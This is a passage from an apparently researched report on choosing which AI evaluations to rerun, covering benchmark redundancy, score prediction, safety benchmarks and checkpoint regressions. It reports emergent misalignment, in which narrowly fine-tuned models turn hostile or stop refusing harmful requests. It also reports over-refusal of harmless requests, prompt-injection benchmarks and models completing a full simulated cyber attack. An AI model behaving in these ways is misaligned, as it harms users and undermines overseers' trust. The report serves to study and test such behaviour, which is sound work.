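| Maths 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
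| Coding | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusals | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

The greedy method adds one evaluation at a time, choosing whichever raises F most. It starts with Maths 1, whose row has the largest total, 2.7. Adding Maths 2 would then raise F by only 0.1, because Maths 1 is already a good proxy for it. Coding would add 0.3 and refusals 0.9, so refusals come second. F is submodular, meaning that an evaluation never adds more to a set than it would to a subset of that set. For this kind of objective, the greedy method provably reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

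The refusal evaluation did well here because the battery is tiny. An evaluation that correlates with nothing else can add at most 1 to F, while a second coding evaluation that improves the proxies for 20 others by 0.1 each adds 2. In a battery of mostly capability tests, the method may not choose an isolated safety evaluation until late. Smola suggests putting mandatory evaluations in the set first and letting the method choose the rest.

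Smola compared facility location with six alternatives on 11 score matrices, judging each by how well the chosen benchmarks predicted the others on models left out of the fit. The closest rival was explained variance, which measures how much of the variation a regression on all the chosen benchmarks would account for. The two performed almost equally well. Both generally did better than entropy, which favours the benchmark that the current set predicts worst, and mutual information, which favours benchmarks that the others predict well. (An earlier version of the paper recommended mutual information, but Smola traced that result to a tie broken by rounding error.)

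Entropy's weakness could be an advantage for regression testing. Smola wants to predict the scores that a developer hasn't measured, and an evaluation unlike any other doesn't help with that. A developer looking for regressions might want to run that evaluation, since no other would reveal a fall in its score. But it could also be unlike the others just because it is noisy, and the correlations alone don't show whether it is.

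The choice of method made little difference where good data were available. In scores from 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, five subjects chosen by facility location explained 92% of the variation in the others, and five chosen at random explained 89%.

### BenchPress, step by step

Matrix completion estimates every missing score for a model from whatever scores it already has, so it doesn't need a fixed set of predictors. The best-developed example for current models is BenchPress, a program that Zeng and Papailiopoulos built from published results.

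The scores were collected in May 2026 from developers' release materials and public leaderboards. The raw table covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with 7.6% of its cells filled. Merging near-duplicates and then keeping only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which filled 23.3% of the cells.

BenchPress fills in the rest in four steps:

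1. It converts each percentage score s to its logit, log(s/(100 − s)). A score of 50 becomes 0, 90 becomes 2.2 and 99 becomes 4.6. On this scale, the rise from 90 to 99 is over six times as large as the rise from 50 to 59. Scores that aren't percentages, such as ratings, stay as they are.
2. It standardises each column by subtracting the column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that easy and hard benchmarks are on the same scale.
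3. It predicts each missing value with the formula below.
4. It reverses the first two steps to turn the prediction back into an ordinary score.

The formula in the third step is

prediction = model average + benchmark average − overall average + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.

The averages capture how strong the model is and how high scores on the benchmark tend to be. The other terms, u₁v₁ and u₂v₂, adjust for how well the model suits the benchmark. Each model has its own u₁ and u₂, and each benchmark has its own v₁ and v₂. The adjustment has rank 2 because it uses two products.

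BenchPress finds these numbers by minimising

Σ(known value − prediction)² + 0.1 × (Σu² + Σv²),

where the first sum covers only the known cells, and the second term discourages extreme values. It holds all the v's fixed and solves for the u's, then holds the u's fixed and solves for the v's, and repeats. The final prediction is an average over ten random starting points.

Suppose a model averages 0.8 on the standardised scale, and the benchmark and overall averages are 0. If the model's pair is (0.5, −0.2) and the benchmark's pair is (0.6, 1.0), the prediction is 0.8 + (0.5 × 0.6) + (−0.2 × 1.0) = 0.9. If the benchmark's logits have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1, the predicted logit is 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, which is a score of about 79%.

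### What the rank-2 result means

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors because, when they hid some known scores and predicted them with a related method, the error was lowest at rank 2. The first factor is general capability, and all 133 benchmarks contribute to it in the same direction. The second separates coding and long-document benchmarks from those for competition maths and agentic web search.

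Two factors also explained more than 90% of the variation in each of the largest blocks of the matrix with no missing scores. But these blocks are small. The one with 13 benchmarks contains only six models, and five factors are always enough to explain the differences among six models, however many skills the benchmarks measure.

Smola needed two factors to explain 90% of the variation across MMLU subjects, but eight to explain the same share in a table of 118 models and 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards. The best rank for prediction can also be lower than the true number of factors when data are scarce, because a few scores per column aren't enough to estimate a third or fourth factor reliably. The rank-2 result is therefore good evidence that two factors predict this matrix well, but weaker evidence that models differ in only two ways.

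### How accurate the predictions are

The median error on hidden scores was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points for predicting each benchmark's average. On an updated matrix from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.43 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a second program to estimate which predictions were reliable. For the 20% of predictions it rated most reliable, the median error was 1.83 points.

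BenchPress's median error of 4.6 points is small enough to tell roughly where a model stands, but an error that size would hide a two-point regression, and half the errors are larger. BenchPress ordered 92.1% of model pairs correctly when their true scores differed by at least five points, but only 83.8% among all pairs that weren't tied. Successive checkpoints often have similar scores. Their prediction errors might partly cancel, since BenchPress could overestimate both in the same way, but the median error doesn't show how often that happens.

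Zeng and Papailiopoulos then asked which benchmarks a developer should run if it can run only a few. They started with none and repeatedly added the benchmark that most reduced the overall error. The first five were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions), Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles). With these five scores, the median error fell to 3.93 points. A cheaper set of GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot (code editing), MATH-500 and AIME 2026 (both maths) gave a median error of 4.55 points.

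Both figures make the predictions look somewhat more accurate than they are, because the calculation counts the five known scores as predictions with zero error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also chose the benchmarks using the same matrix they used to measure the result. They acknowledge that the sets are specific to this snapshot and that the figures don't show how well the sets would transfer.

Smola's results support that warning. On an earlier BenchPress matrix with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, Smola tested several selection methods on held-out models, and none was significantly better than choosing benchmarks at random. The estimated correlations implied that five benchmarks chosen by explained variance would account for 76% of the variation in the others, but they predicted those scores slightly worse than each benchmark's average did. This shows that when most scores are missing, a redundancy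 estimate can greatly overstate how well the chosen benchmarks predict the rest. It doesn't refute the 3.93-point result, because Smola used a different predictor and a smaller matrix.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also warn that being able to predict a benchmark's score from other scores does not prove the benchmark unnecessary. Running the benchmark can show where a model fails, whereas an inferred score of 79% does not identify the questions it got wrong. Running it can also show whether the model may have seen the questions during training and how it copes with new kinds of data. Benchmark results also influence what developers try to improve.

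### Whether safety evaluations are redundant too

Nearly all of this evidence concerns capabilities. Only one of the 133 columns in the BenchPress matrix, a score from the OLMES suite, is labeled as safety. A broader count could add five columns on hallucination and factual accuracy, and CyberGym, which tests whether agents can reproduce software vulnerabilities. The safety column is also the hardest to predict from a single other benchmark. Its best predictor is HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, which has a correlation of 0.62 with it and accounts for less than 40% of its variation.

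Research on cheaper testing also includes little work on safety. In Ling and colleagues' catalogue, six of the 119 papers have a safety label. Only two of those six reduce the number of test prompts, while the other four save on human or automated grading.

A set of benchmarks chosen for capabilities may not also represent safety. When Smola left a whole group of benchmarks out of the selection, the chosen set predicted scores on that group no better than a random set did.

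Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made the broadest direct comparison in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, running 53 models on 39 safety and 17 capability benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly. Capability benchmarks often agreed as closely across groups, such as reasoning and knowledge, as within them, but safety benchmarks in the same group often agreed only weakly. Two safety evaluations with the same label, such as "bias", may therefore not be substitutes for each other.

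Some safety benchmarks look redundant with capability tests. Ranking models by accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, produced an order closer to that of reasoning benchmarks than to that of other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in commercial model releases. A pruning method would reasonably discard BBQ as a duplicate of a reasoning test, leaving the battery with no bias evaluation, though it may not have had a good one before.

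Agreement between benchmarks is even weaker for agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared the rankings of twelve models on four benchmarks covering misuse, resistance to malicious instructions hidden in an agent's data, and misaligned behaviour. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), no better than chance. Patterns seen in so few models can also disappear when more are added. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) describes an apparent trade-off between two agent-safety benchmarks that vanished when the comparison grew to 18 models. A standard statistical test on those 18 models found no common safety factor.

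Safety benchmarks may agree weakly because they score responses differently, even if they measure the same kind of safety. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) tested 13 models on the prompts from five popular harm benchmarks and scored each set of responses with all five benchmarks' scoring methods. Changing the scoring method introduced more variation than changing the prompts. The benchmarks ranked models similarly for concrete harms such as fraud, but not for harms that depend more on context, such as privacy violations and hate. A developer that standardised the scoring might find more overlap among its safety evaluations than the published scores suggest.

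Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained 47% of the variation across their eight benchmarks. Three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89, so a developer could plausibly use one as a proxy for the other. Refusal strictness had almost no relationship with truthfulness, so a test of one could not replace a test of the other.

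The most troublesome case for pruning is OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look dangerous. Its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench were between −0.67 and −0.77, because models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. Facility location, as Smola uses it, counts a negative correlation as zero, so neither benchmark would count as a proxy for OR-Bench-Hard. Explained variance squares the correlation, so either benchmark would account for 45% to 59% of the variation in OR-Bench-Hard, which makes dropping it more likely. The developer would then have to infer the rate of unnecessary refusals from a trade-off that safety training is often meant to weaken.

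## Why a redundant evaluation can matter again at a later checkpoint

A correlation between two evaluations is measured across different models, so it may not hold for changes within one model, which is where regressions occur. Public score matrices cover models of very different strength, and nearly any evaluation ranks the strongest above the weakest, so high correlations are common. Successive checkpoints of one model are often about equally strong and may differ in something narrower, such as a new batch of training examples on refusals. Two evaluations that both track general strength can respond differently to that change.

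### Agreement across models and agreement in changes

Suppose a model's scores on evaluations A and B are

A = g + a and B = g + b,

where g is general ability, expressed in points, and a and b are parts specific to each evaluation. If g, a and b vary independently, and a and b vary by the same amount, the correlation between A and B is

r = s² / (s² + e²),

where s is the standard deviation of the shared part and e is the standard deviation of each specific part. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

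| What varies | Shared part (s) | Specific part (e) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores across many models | 15 points | 3 points | 225/234 = 0.96 |
| Changes between successive checkpoints | 1 point | 2 points | 1/5 = 0.20 |

Both rows can be true of the same two evaluations. A developer who looks only at the first row will drop B as redundant. But if the changes follow a normal distribution centred on zero, when B falls by 3 points or more, A falls by that much only about 16% of the time. If the changes were unrelated, the figure would be 9%.

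The developer could still predict B's score fairly well. A prediction from A, using the correlation across models, would have errors with a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. Assuming that B's score hasn't changed since the last checkpoint would reduce that to 2.24 points, but this assumption can never reveal a regression. Adjusting this prediction for the change in A only lowers the standard deviation to 2.19 points. Accuracy in predicting scores is therefore a poor guide to whether a developer would notice a change.

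How closely real evaluations resemble this example depends on the update. If a training run goes badly wrong and the model gets worse at nearly everything, most of the change is in the shared part, so a drop on A is a good warning of a drop on B. If the developer further trains the model on one narrow kind of data, most of the change may be in the specific parts. B can then become necessary again, as test t2 did in the C example.

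The specific parts include run-to-run variation. If each score varied randomly with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, chance alone would give the changes a standard deviation of about 2 points. The low correlation in the second row could then come entirely from chance, and dropping B would lose nothing. The case for keeping B depends on how much of its specific change is real, which a developer can't tell from one run per checkpoint.

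A developer could use its own past checkpoints to estimate directly how changes in two evaluations' scores are correlated, but the estimate would be imprecise. Twelve checkpoints provide only eleven changes, so if the true correlation were 0.2, the estimate could easily fall anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.7.

### How well scores predict a new model

Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured BenchPress's median error of 4.6 points by hiding some scores of models whose other scores stayed in the matrix. They also ran a stricter test on 27 models released after DeepSeek-R1 and up to GPT-5.1, each with more than 20 published scores. For each model, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, gave it a few of the new model's scores, chosen at random, and predicted the rest.

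| Known scores for the new model | Median error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 points |
| 5 | 4.83 points |
| 10 | 2.57 points |

Here too, the known scores count as predictions with zero error, so the table understates typical errors on the unknown scores. The understatement is largest in the last row, where the figure looks almost good enough for regression testing. If a model has 25 published scores and ten are revealed, ten of its 25 errors are zero by construction, and the median of all 25 is only the third-smallest of the 15 real prediction errors. The effect is milder with five known scores, where the median would be the eighth-smallest of 20.

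BenchPress is also less accurate at ranking models whose scores are close. Its accuracy was 83.8% for all untied pairs of models, 86.3% for pairs at least one point apart, 88.0% for those at least two points apart, and 92.1% for those at least five points apart. Pairs at least five points apart make up 77% of the total. If these percentages applied to all the pairs pooled together, BenchPress would have ordered only about 56% of the pairs less than five points apart correctly, which is hardly better than chance. This estimate is rough because Zeng and Papailiopoulos report medians across benchmarks. A regression of two or three points falls among these closer pairs.

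A developer should be able to predict scores more accurately from its own records than from public scores, because it can test every checkpoint in the same way, while the public scores come from many sources that used different prompts and settings. BenchPress was also more accurate for models with a strongly correlated peer in the matrix, and a new checkpoint normally has one in the previous checkpoint. However, as the example above shows, changes in scores between checkpoints could remain just as hard to predict.

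Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found that older data gave worse predictions. They predicted scores for the newest third of their models from three known scores per model, and the error was higher when they fitted BenchPress to the oldest third than to the middle third. Using two factors still gave the lowest error when they predicted newer models from older ones, so the broad structure of the scores seems fairly durable, but the details become outdated. To keep a redundancy judgement up to date, the developer needs recent scores on the evaluations it wanted to stop running.

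### Models stronger than any before them

Predictions can be much less accurate when the new model is stronger than all the models used to fit them. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways of estimating a model's full score from 50 items, on 19 benchmarks with at least 84 models each. In one test, they fitted the methods to a random 75% of the models and estimated the scores of the rest. In the other, they fitted them to the weakest half and estimated the scores of the strongest 30%. The table gives average errors, in percentage points, for five of the methods.

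| Method | Models similar to earlier ones | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average over random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Anchor Points (weighted clusters) | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| GP-IRT (clusters and item response theory) | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW (average with a correction) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression predicts the full score from the results on 50 particular items. Among similar models this cuts the error by more than a third, but a relationship fitted to weak models can be badly wrong for strong ones. Even with 200 items, the regression's error on stronger models was 11.1 points, while the plain average's error had dropped to 2.0.

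AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) holds up better because it uses past results only to correct for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose a new model gets 60% of 50 random items right, out of 1,000. A regression on earlier models' answers predicts that it should get 58% on those 50 items and 62% on the other 950. The sample therefore seems slightly harder than the rest, and AIPW raises the estimate by 0.95 × (62 − 58) points, to 63.8%. If the predictions are useless, the correction tends towards zero as the sample grows, and the estimate still converges on the true score. AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks in the harder test, but the gain was modest. Doubling the random sample to 100 items reduced the error further, to 3.1 points.

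This test is harsher than most checkpoint comparisons because it leaves a wide gap between the weakest half and the strongest 30%. A slightly updated model would probably resemble its predecessors much more closely. Zhang and colleagues measured resemblance by how often two models get the same items right and wrong, beyond what chance would produce. If two models each score 80%, chance alone would make them agree on 68% of items, so agreement on 84% gives a similarity of (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Nearly every method had larger errors on models less similar to the earlier ones, though the plain average did not. A developer can therefore rely more on past results after a minor update than after a new generation, but may not know which kind of update it has made until it has run the tests.

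Whole benchmarks pose a similar problem. Smola split the models in several score matrices by date, used the older models to choose five benchmarks, and predicted the newer models' scores on the rest. At first, the choices seemed to remain useful for newer models. On HELM Lite, a suite of general language benchmarks, Smola used facility location, which favors sets that contain a good proxy for each benchmark. The predictions explained 72% of the variation among newer models, compared with 69% when the same models were split at random.

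But Smola measured that variation from the *older* models' average. If the old models averaged 50 on a benchmark and the new ones all scored between 78 and 82, predicting 80 for every new model would explain almost all the variation around 50 without distinguishing one new model from another. Smola therefore repeated the calculation using the new models' own average. On HELM Lite, the explained share fell to 37%, about 31 percentage points lower than for random splits.

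The decline was worse in data from the research group Epoch AI. With a cutoff of January 2025, facility location's R² was 0.635 by the first measure and −0.963 by the second. A negative value means the predictions had larger squared errors than guessing the new models' average every time, and none of the methods scored above zero. The results were much better on a 2026 collection of scores for text-embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search and comparison. The adjusted R² there was 0.515. Each result comes from a single split by date, and the adjusted figures have no error bars. Smola leaves open how quickly a selection goes out of date.

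A related experiment suggests that the chosen benchmarks can stay the same and still become worse proxies. Smola held out each family of related text-embedding models in turn. The selected benchmarks barely changed, but the explained share averaged 15 percentage points lower than in ordinary cross-validation. On MMLU, the selection didn't change and the loss was only 2 points. Reselecting the benchmarks would not have fixed the problem, because the held-out family's scores were related to one another differently.

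### An update that separates two evaluations

Compressing a model so that it costs less to run can break a correlation between two evaluations. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) compressed Qwen3-8B, a small language model, by setting half its weights to zero without retraining it. They then asked the original and compressed models the same questions in several languages, in two main formats. In open generation, the model wrote its answer. In multiple choice, the researchers calculated the probability the model gave each of four options and counted the most probable one as its answer.

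Among questions that the original model got right in both multiple choice and open generation, the compressed model still got some right in multiple choice but failed them in open generation. This happened for 12% of the English questions, 34% of the Russian, 39% of the Swahili and 50% of the Bengali. Relative to the accuracy each format had to lose, the average drop was 0.21 for open generation and 0.05 for multiple choice.

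The multiple-choice and open-generation evaluations contain identical questions, so they are about as close as two proxies can be. Their results diverged because they depend on different features of the model's probabilities. When the compressed model failed only in open generation, the first token of the correct answer had typically slipped from first place to third or fourth. Open generation used the single most probable token at each step, so that small slip was enough to change the answer. Multiple choice compared only the four listed answers, and the tokens that had overtaken the correct one usually weren't among them.

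A developer could also have missed the problem by testing only in written English, where accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 21.3 in Swahili. Another way to miss it would have been to give credit if any of ten sampled answers was right. That score would have fallen by only 0.7 points across the languages, while accuracy on the single most probable answer fell by 9.1.

Some of the damage may be less serious than it looks. In one example, the original model dated the discovery of the Azores to "Around 1427" and the compressed model answered "the 15th century". Wen and colleagues count the second answer as wrong, but it is correct, though less precise. Adding one worked example to the prompt also closed most of the gap between the two models in Arabic, Swahili and Russian, which suggests that part of the loss was in the form of the answers. Even so, users who didn't include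 such an example would have received worse answers, and the multiple-choice score would have shown little of the decline.

The pattern also appeared in Mistral-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini, and on a second set of questions. Smaller Qwen models more often lost the ability to pick the right option too, so a multiple-choice test would have shown more of the damage. Removing half of a model's weights is a drastic change, and the study doesn't show how often ordinary training has a similar effect. It does show that a single change that developers have a commercial reason to make can break a strong relationship between two evaluations.

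### Evaluations stuck at the floor or the ceiling

An evaluation on which every model scores close to 0% or 100% is redundant by nearly every test, so it looks like the easiest one to drop. Like the 30 physics questions that Artificial Analysis leaves out, it can't help rank models. If all the scores are exactly equal, its correlation with any other evaluation is undefined. Its scores are also very easy to predict. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that BenchPress made smaller errors on benchmarks where the models' scores were close together, as one would expect, since guessing the usual score is then nearly always right.

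This reasoning assumes that the next model will also score close to 0% or 100%. Scores can leave the floor very quickly when a task has many steps and the model gets credit only for finishing. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the model has the same independent chance of completing each one:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
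| 99% | 82% |

A model whose accuracy on single steps rises from 80% to 90% can still fail most of the time on a task that requires several steps in a row. If its accuracy then rises to 99%, it can succeed most of the time. The score on the whole task can therefore jump even though the underlying skill improves gradually.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw a jump like this on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. A cyber range is a simulated network in which evaluators test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the later GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in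 every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026).

AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary user could get them to do. The two generations also come from different product lines, Sol and Astra, and OpenAI's unreleased checkpoints may have shown a more gradual rise. But anyone testing only these released models would have seen the score go from 0% to 100% in one step.

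For a dangerous capability, zero is the best possible score and the one most worth rechecking. An evaluator who pruned by past scores would still have had every reason to drop Zero Energy after GPT-5.6 Sol, because it was expensive to build and the model scored zero.

Other cyber evaluations might have given some warning. Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones by April 2026, so AISI knew that models were improving at this kind of task. But AISI had expected the harder range, Zero Energy, to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If the people who built the range misjudged the date even with results from easier ranges, a correlation fitted to earlier models would be unlikely to do better, since the data would have included no successes on Zero Energy.

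When scores are at ceiling, the concern is the opposite, that a later model will lose an ability its predecessors all had. A saturated evaluation has an advantage in detecting this loss, because chance moves its score less. On 500 independent items, the standard error is 2.2 points for a model with a true success rate of 50%, but only 0.4 points for one with a rate of 99%. A three-point fall could easily be chance if the earlier score was 50%, but probably isn't if it was 99%.

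The advantage applies mainly to failures specific to that evaluation. If general ability declines slightly, the score on a very easy test will barely change. In the item-response model with discrimination a = 1, losing one unit of ability lowers the expected score from 50% to 27% on a test matched to the model's ability, but only from 99% to 97% on one that the model has nearly saturated. The matched test detects that kind of decline better, even allowing for its larger standard error. A developer can therefore reasonably drop a saturated maths test if it still runs a harder one. That reasoning doesn't extend to a saturated test of whether the model answers harmless medical questions, because a harder maths or coding test wouldn't reveal a new tendency to refuse them. The medical test may also need only a few hundred short answers per checkpoint.

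## Choosing which evaluations to rerun for a new checkpoint

A developer that keeps its whole battery can still save money by running only part of it on each checkpoint. This does no harm if the skipped evaluations would have given the same results as last time. Engineers can guarantee that for ordinary software if the program and its tests meet certain conditions.

### Tracing a code change to its tests

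*Scaling Regression Testing to Large Software Systems* (Orso, Shi and Harrold, 2004) describes a method of safe selection for Java programs, which means rerunning every test that the change could affect. While the tests run on the old version, a tool records each step a test takes from one statement to the next. This produces a coverage matrix, with one row per step and one column per test. Another tool compares the old and new code and lists the "dangerous edges", the steps that may now lead to different behaviour. The tester then reruns every test marked in the rows for those steps.

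In their example, class A inherits the method foo from its parent class, SuperA. The developer then gives A its own version of foo. Class B is unchanged, but one of its lines calls foo on an object that may belong to SuperA, A or A's subclass, SubA. If the object belongs to A or SubA, that line now runs the new code.

| Step in the old program | t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B calls foo on a SuperA object | ✓ | | | |
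| B calls foo on an A object (dangerous) | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| B calls foo on a SubA object (dangerous) | | | | ✓ |

The tester reruns t2 and t4. The method finds the right tests even though the change affects a class that nobody edited, because it follows the references between classes.

On three programs of 70,000 to more than 500,000 lines, this saved an average of 19%, 36% and 63% of the testing time. The time any selection method saves is the time to run the full suite minus the time to select tests and run them. With an earlier, more detailed method, selecting tests for one of the programs took longer than running the full suite.

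Like the experiments on reduction, the guarantee depends on tests that behave the same way on every run. The surrounding software, such as the program's libraries, must also stay the same.

### Why a weight update can't be traced

For a language model, nearly every cell of the matrix would have a mark and nearly every row would be dangerous. The lookup would therefore select the whole battery, which is safe but saves no work. The matrix would have gaps for models that send each token through only some of their weights, but the lookup would normally still select the whole battery because an update also changes the weights that all tokens share.

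A developer can still trace some changes to the evaluations they affect. If it edits only a tool that agents use in two evaluations, ordinary safe selection can identify those two. But an edit to the model's standing instructions could affect every evaluation, because the model reads them on every item.

### Whether training data can replace the trace

A developer knows what it trained the model on and could use that record in place of a list of changed lines of code. After training on medical questions, for example, it would rerun the medical evaluations. This would work if training on one subject affected the model's performance only on that subject.

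Fine-tuning a model (training it further) on harmful examples from one narrow domain sometimes makes it behave badly in unrelated contexts. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In the best-known experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from weakened refusals, where a fine-tuned model complies with harmful requests it would once have declined.

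Attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both from families with more than 200 billion parameters. The effect's severity rose with model size (r = 0.67). *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it brittle. A small number of well-behaved examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but this depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

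These results suggest that emergent misalignment is less common than the early experiments implied, but they don't show that developers can reliably choose evaluations based on the training data. If something as incidental as response length can change the outcome, knowing the subject of the data isn't enough. The effect was also most consistent in the largest models tested, which are the closest to those that leading companies release. However, the usual experiments train models on deliberately harmful examples, so they don't show how often an ordinary update affects behavior unrelated to its training data.

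*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models mastered the task they were training on before they became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept more than 90% of the task performance. Two neighbouring checkpoints can therefore have similar scores on that task while only the later one is misaligned, so a developer that reran only the task's evaluation could easily choose the misaligned one. The paper recommends measuring alignment at intermediate checkpoints as well as at the end.

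A rerun evaluation can still miss misalignment if it doesn't test the contexts where the misalignment appears. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues on three countermeasures that developers use in production. All three reduced the misalignment, but what remained appeared only in particular contexts, some of them harmless.

Researchers still disagree about why training on a narrow task can cause broader misalignment. One explanation is that it strengthens a misaligned persona already latent in the model, another is that the model responds to the intent the data implies, and a third is that the training process itself is responsible. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looked for the components involved by ranking attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and found that three of the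 top five locations appeared in every fine-tuned model. If those heads prove to cause the misalignment, a developer could monitor them after each update. That might show when to rerun a misalignment evaluation, but it would not help the developer choose among the other evaluations in the battery.

### Choosing by the harm a regression would do

A developer that can't tell which evaluations an update will affect can still decide which regressions would be worst to miss. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose a system like this for companies that build products on another company's model, which may change without notice. The company sorts its tests into risk categories, sets a threshold for each and holds back the update if any category falls short. For a coding assistant, they suggest that more than 95% of database code should pass its tests, all structured data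 should follow the required format, and no code should fail a security check.

Chishti and colleagues tried the idea on seven Claude models with 25 prompts in three categories, running each prompt three to five times. Code for logging in users stayed stable across models, while structured output changed more. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript on a task that called for Python, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data that a receiving program might not expect. With Sonnet 4, one database function passed every test one day and failed one test the next. They suspect an unannounced change by the provider, but with so few runs the failure could easily be chance.

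The company runs every category of test after every update, so this system doesn't reduce the number of tests. Chishti and colleagues leave cheaper, adaptive testing as an open problem, but a developer could use the same reasoning to choose a minimum set of evaluations to run on every checkpoint. An evaluation of harmless medical requests would then still be run even if many earlier checkpoints had shown no problems. The weakness is that someone has to foresee the harm. Chishti and colleagues wrote their prompts by hand around failures they expected, and they acknowledge that they can't guarantee adequate coverage.

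### Testing a few items from every group

Another approach is to test every part of an evaluation lightly and use the results to decide where to test more. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, using an agent that works by typing commands. Their method has five steps:

1. Run all 500 items on the old version, and keep the result and the log of each attempt.
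2. Calculate ten measures from each log, such as the share of turns the agent spent testing its repair and how far it concentrated its edits on one file.
3. Divide the items into small groups, called slices, of 5 to 19 items. A search program looks for slices whose items have similar measures and the same result, so that the old version solved nearly all of them or nearly none.
4. Run between one and four representatives of each slice on the new version.
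5. Rank the slices. A classifier predicts whether each slice got worse, improved or stayed the same, using the change in its representatives' failure rate and the share of the slice that they make up. Slices that it predicts got worse go to the top.

The developer then works down the list until the money runs out. Muse and colleagues tested the method on two changes of model and two changes to the agent's instructions. They scored each ranking by the area under a curve showing the share of worsened slices a tester has found at each point in the list.

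| Change | Items solved, old and new | Slices that got worse | Random order | CASPER, 1 item per slice | CASPER, 4 items per slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4%, 63.4% | 13 of 52 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4%, 76.8% | 7 of 52 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| First change of instructions | 56.4%, 50.6% | 28 of 52 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
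| Second change of instructions | 37.8%, 62.4% | 12 of 60 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Before scoring, Muse and colleagues discarded slices at random until half of those left had got worse. On this balanced set, the area under the whole curve should be about 0.5 for a random order and 0.75 for a perfect one. The table's scores for random order are below 0.5, so the calculation apparently leaves out part of the curve, and the scores mean little except in comparison with one another.

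Developers can't always tell from a written record of a change which tasks it will affect. The first change of instructions mainly revised the rules for submitting finished work, including the name of the command, yet more than half the slices got worse. The developers had a line-by-line record of the edit, but nothing in it indicated which repair tasks would be affected. The second change raised the overall score by 24.6 points, but a fifth of the slices still got worse.

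Some of those slices may have got worse only by chance. Muse and colleagues ran each item once per version and count a slice as worse if its failure rate rises at all, so one extra failure is enough. Their way of forming slices also makes chance regressions more likely, because a slice in which the old version solved every item can only stay the same or get worse.

CASPER beat a random order by 8% to 49%, depending on the change and the number of representatives. These figures use whichever of 12 variants did best for each change, which a developer couldn't know in advance. Averaged over all 12 variants, the gains with four representatives were 28% to 45%. With three representatives on the Claude update, the variants' scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.52, and the weakest variant did worse than a random order.

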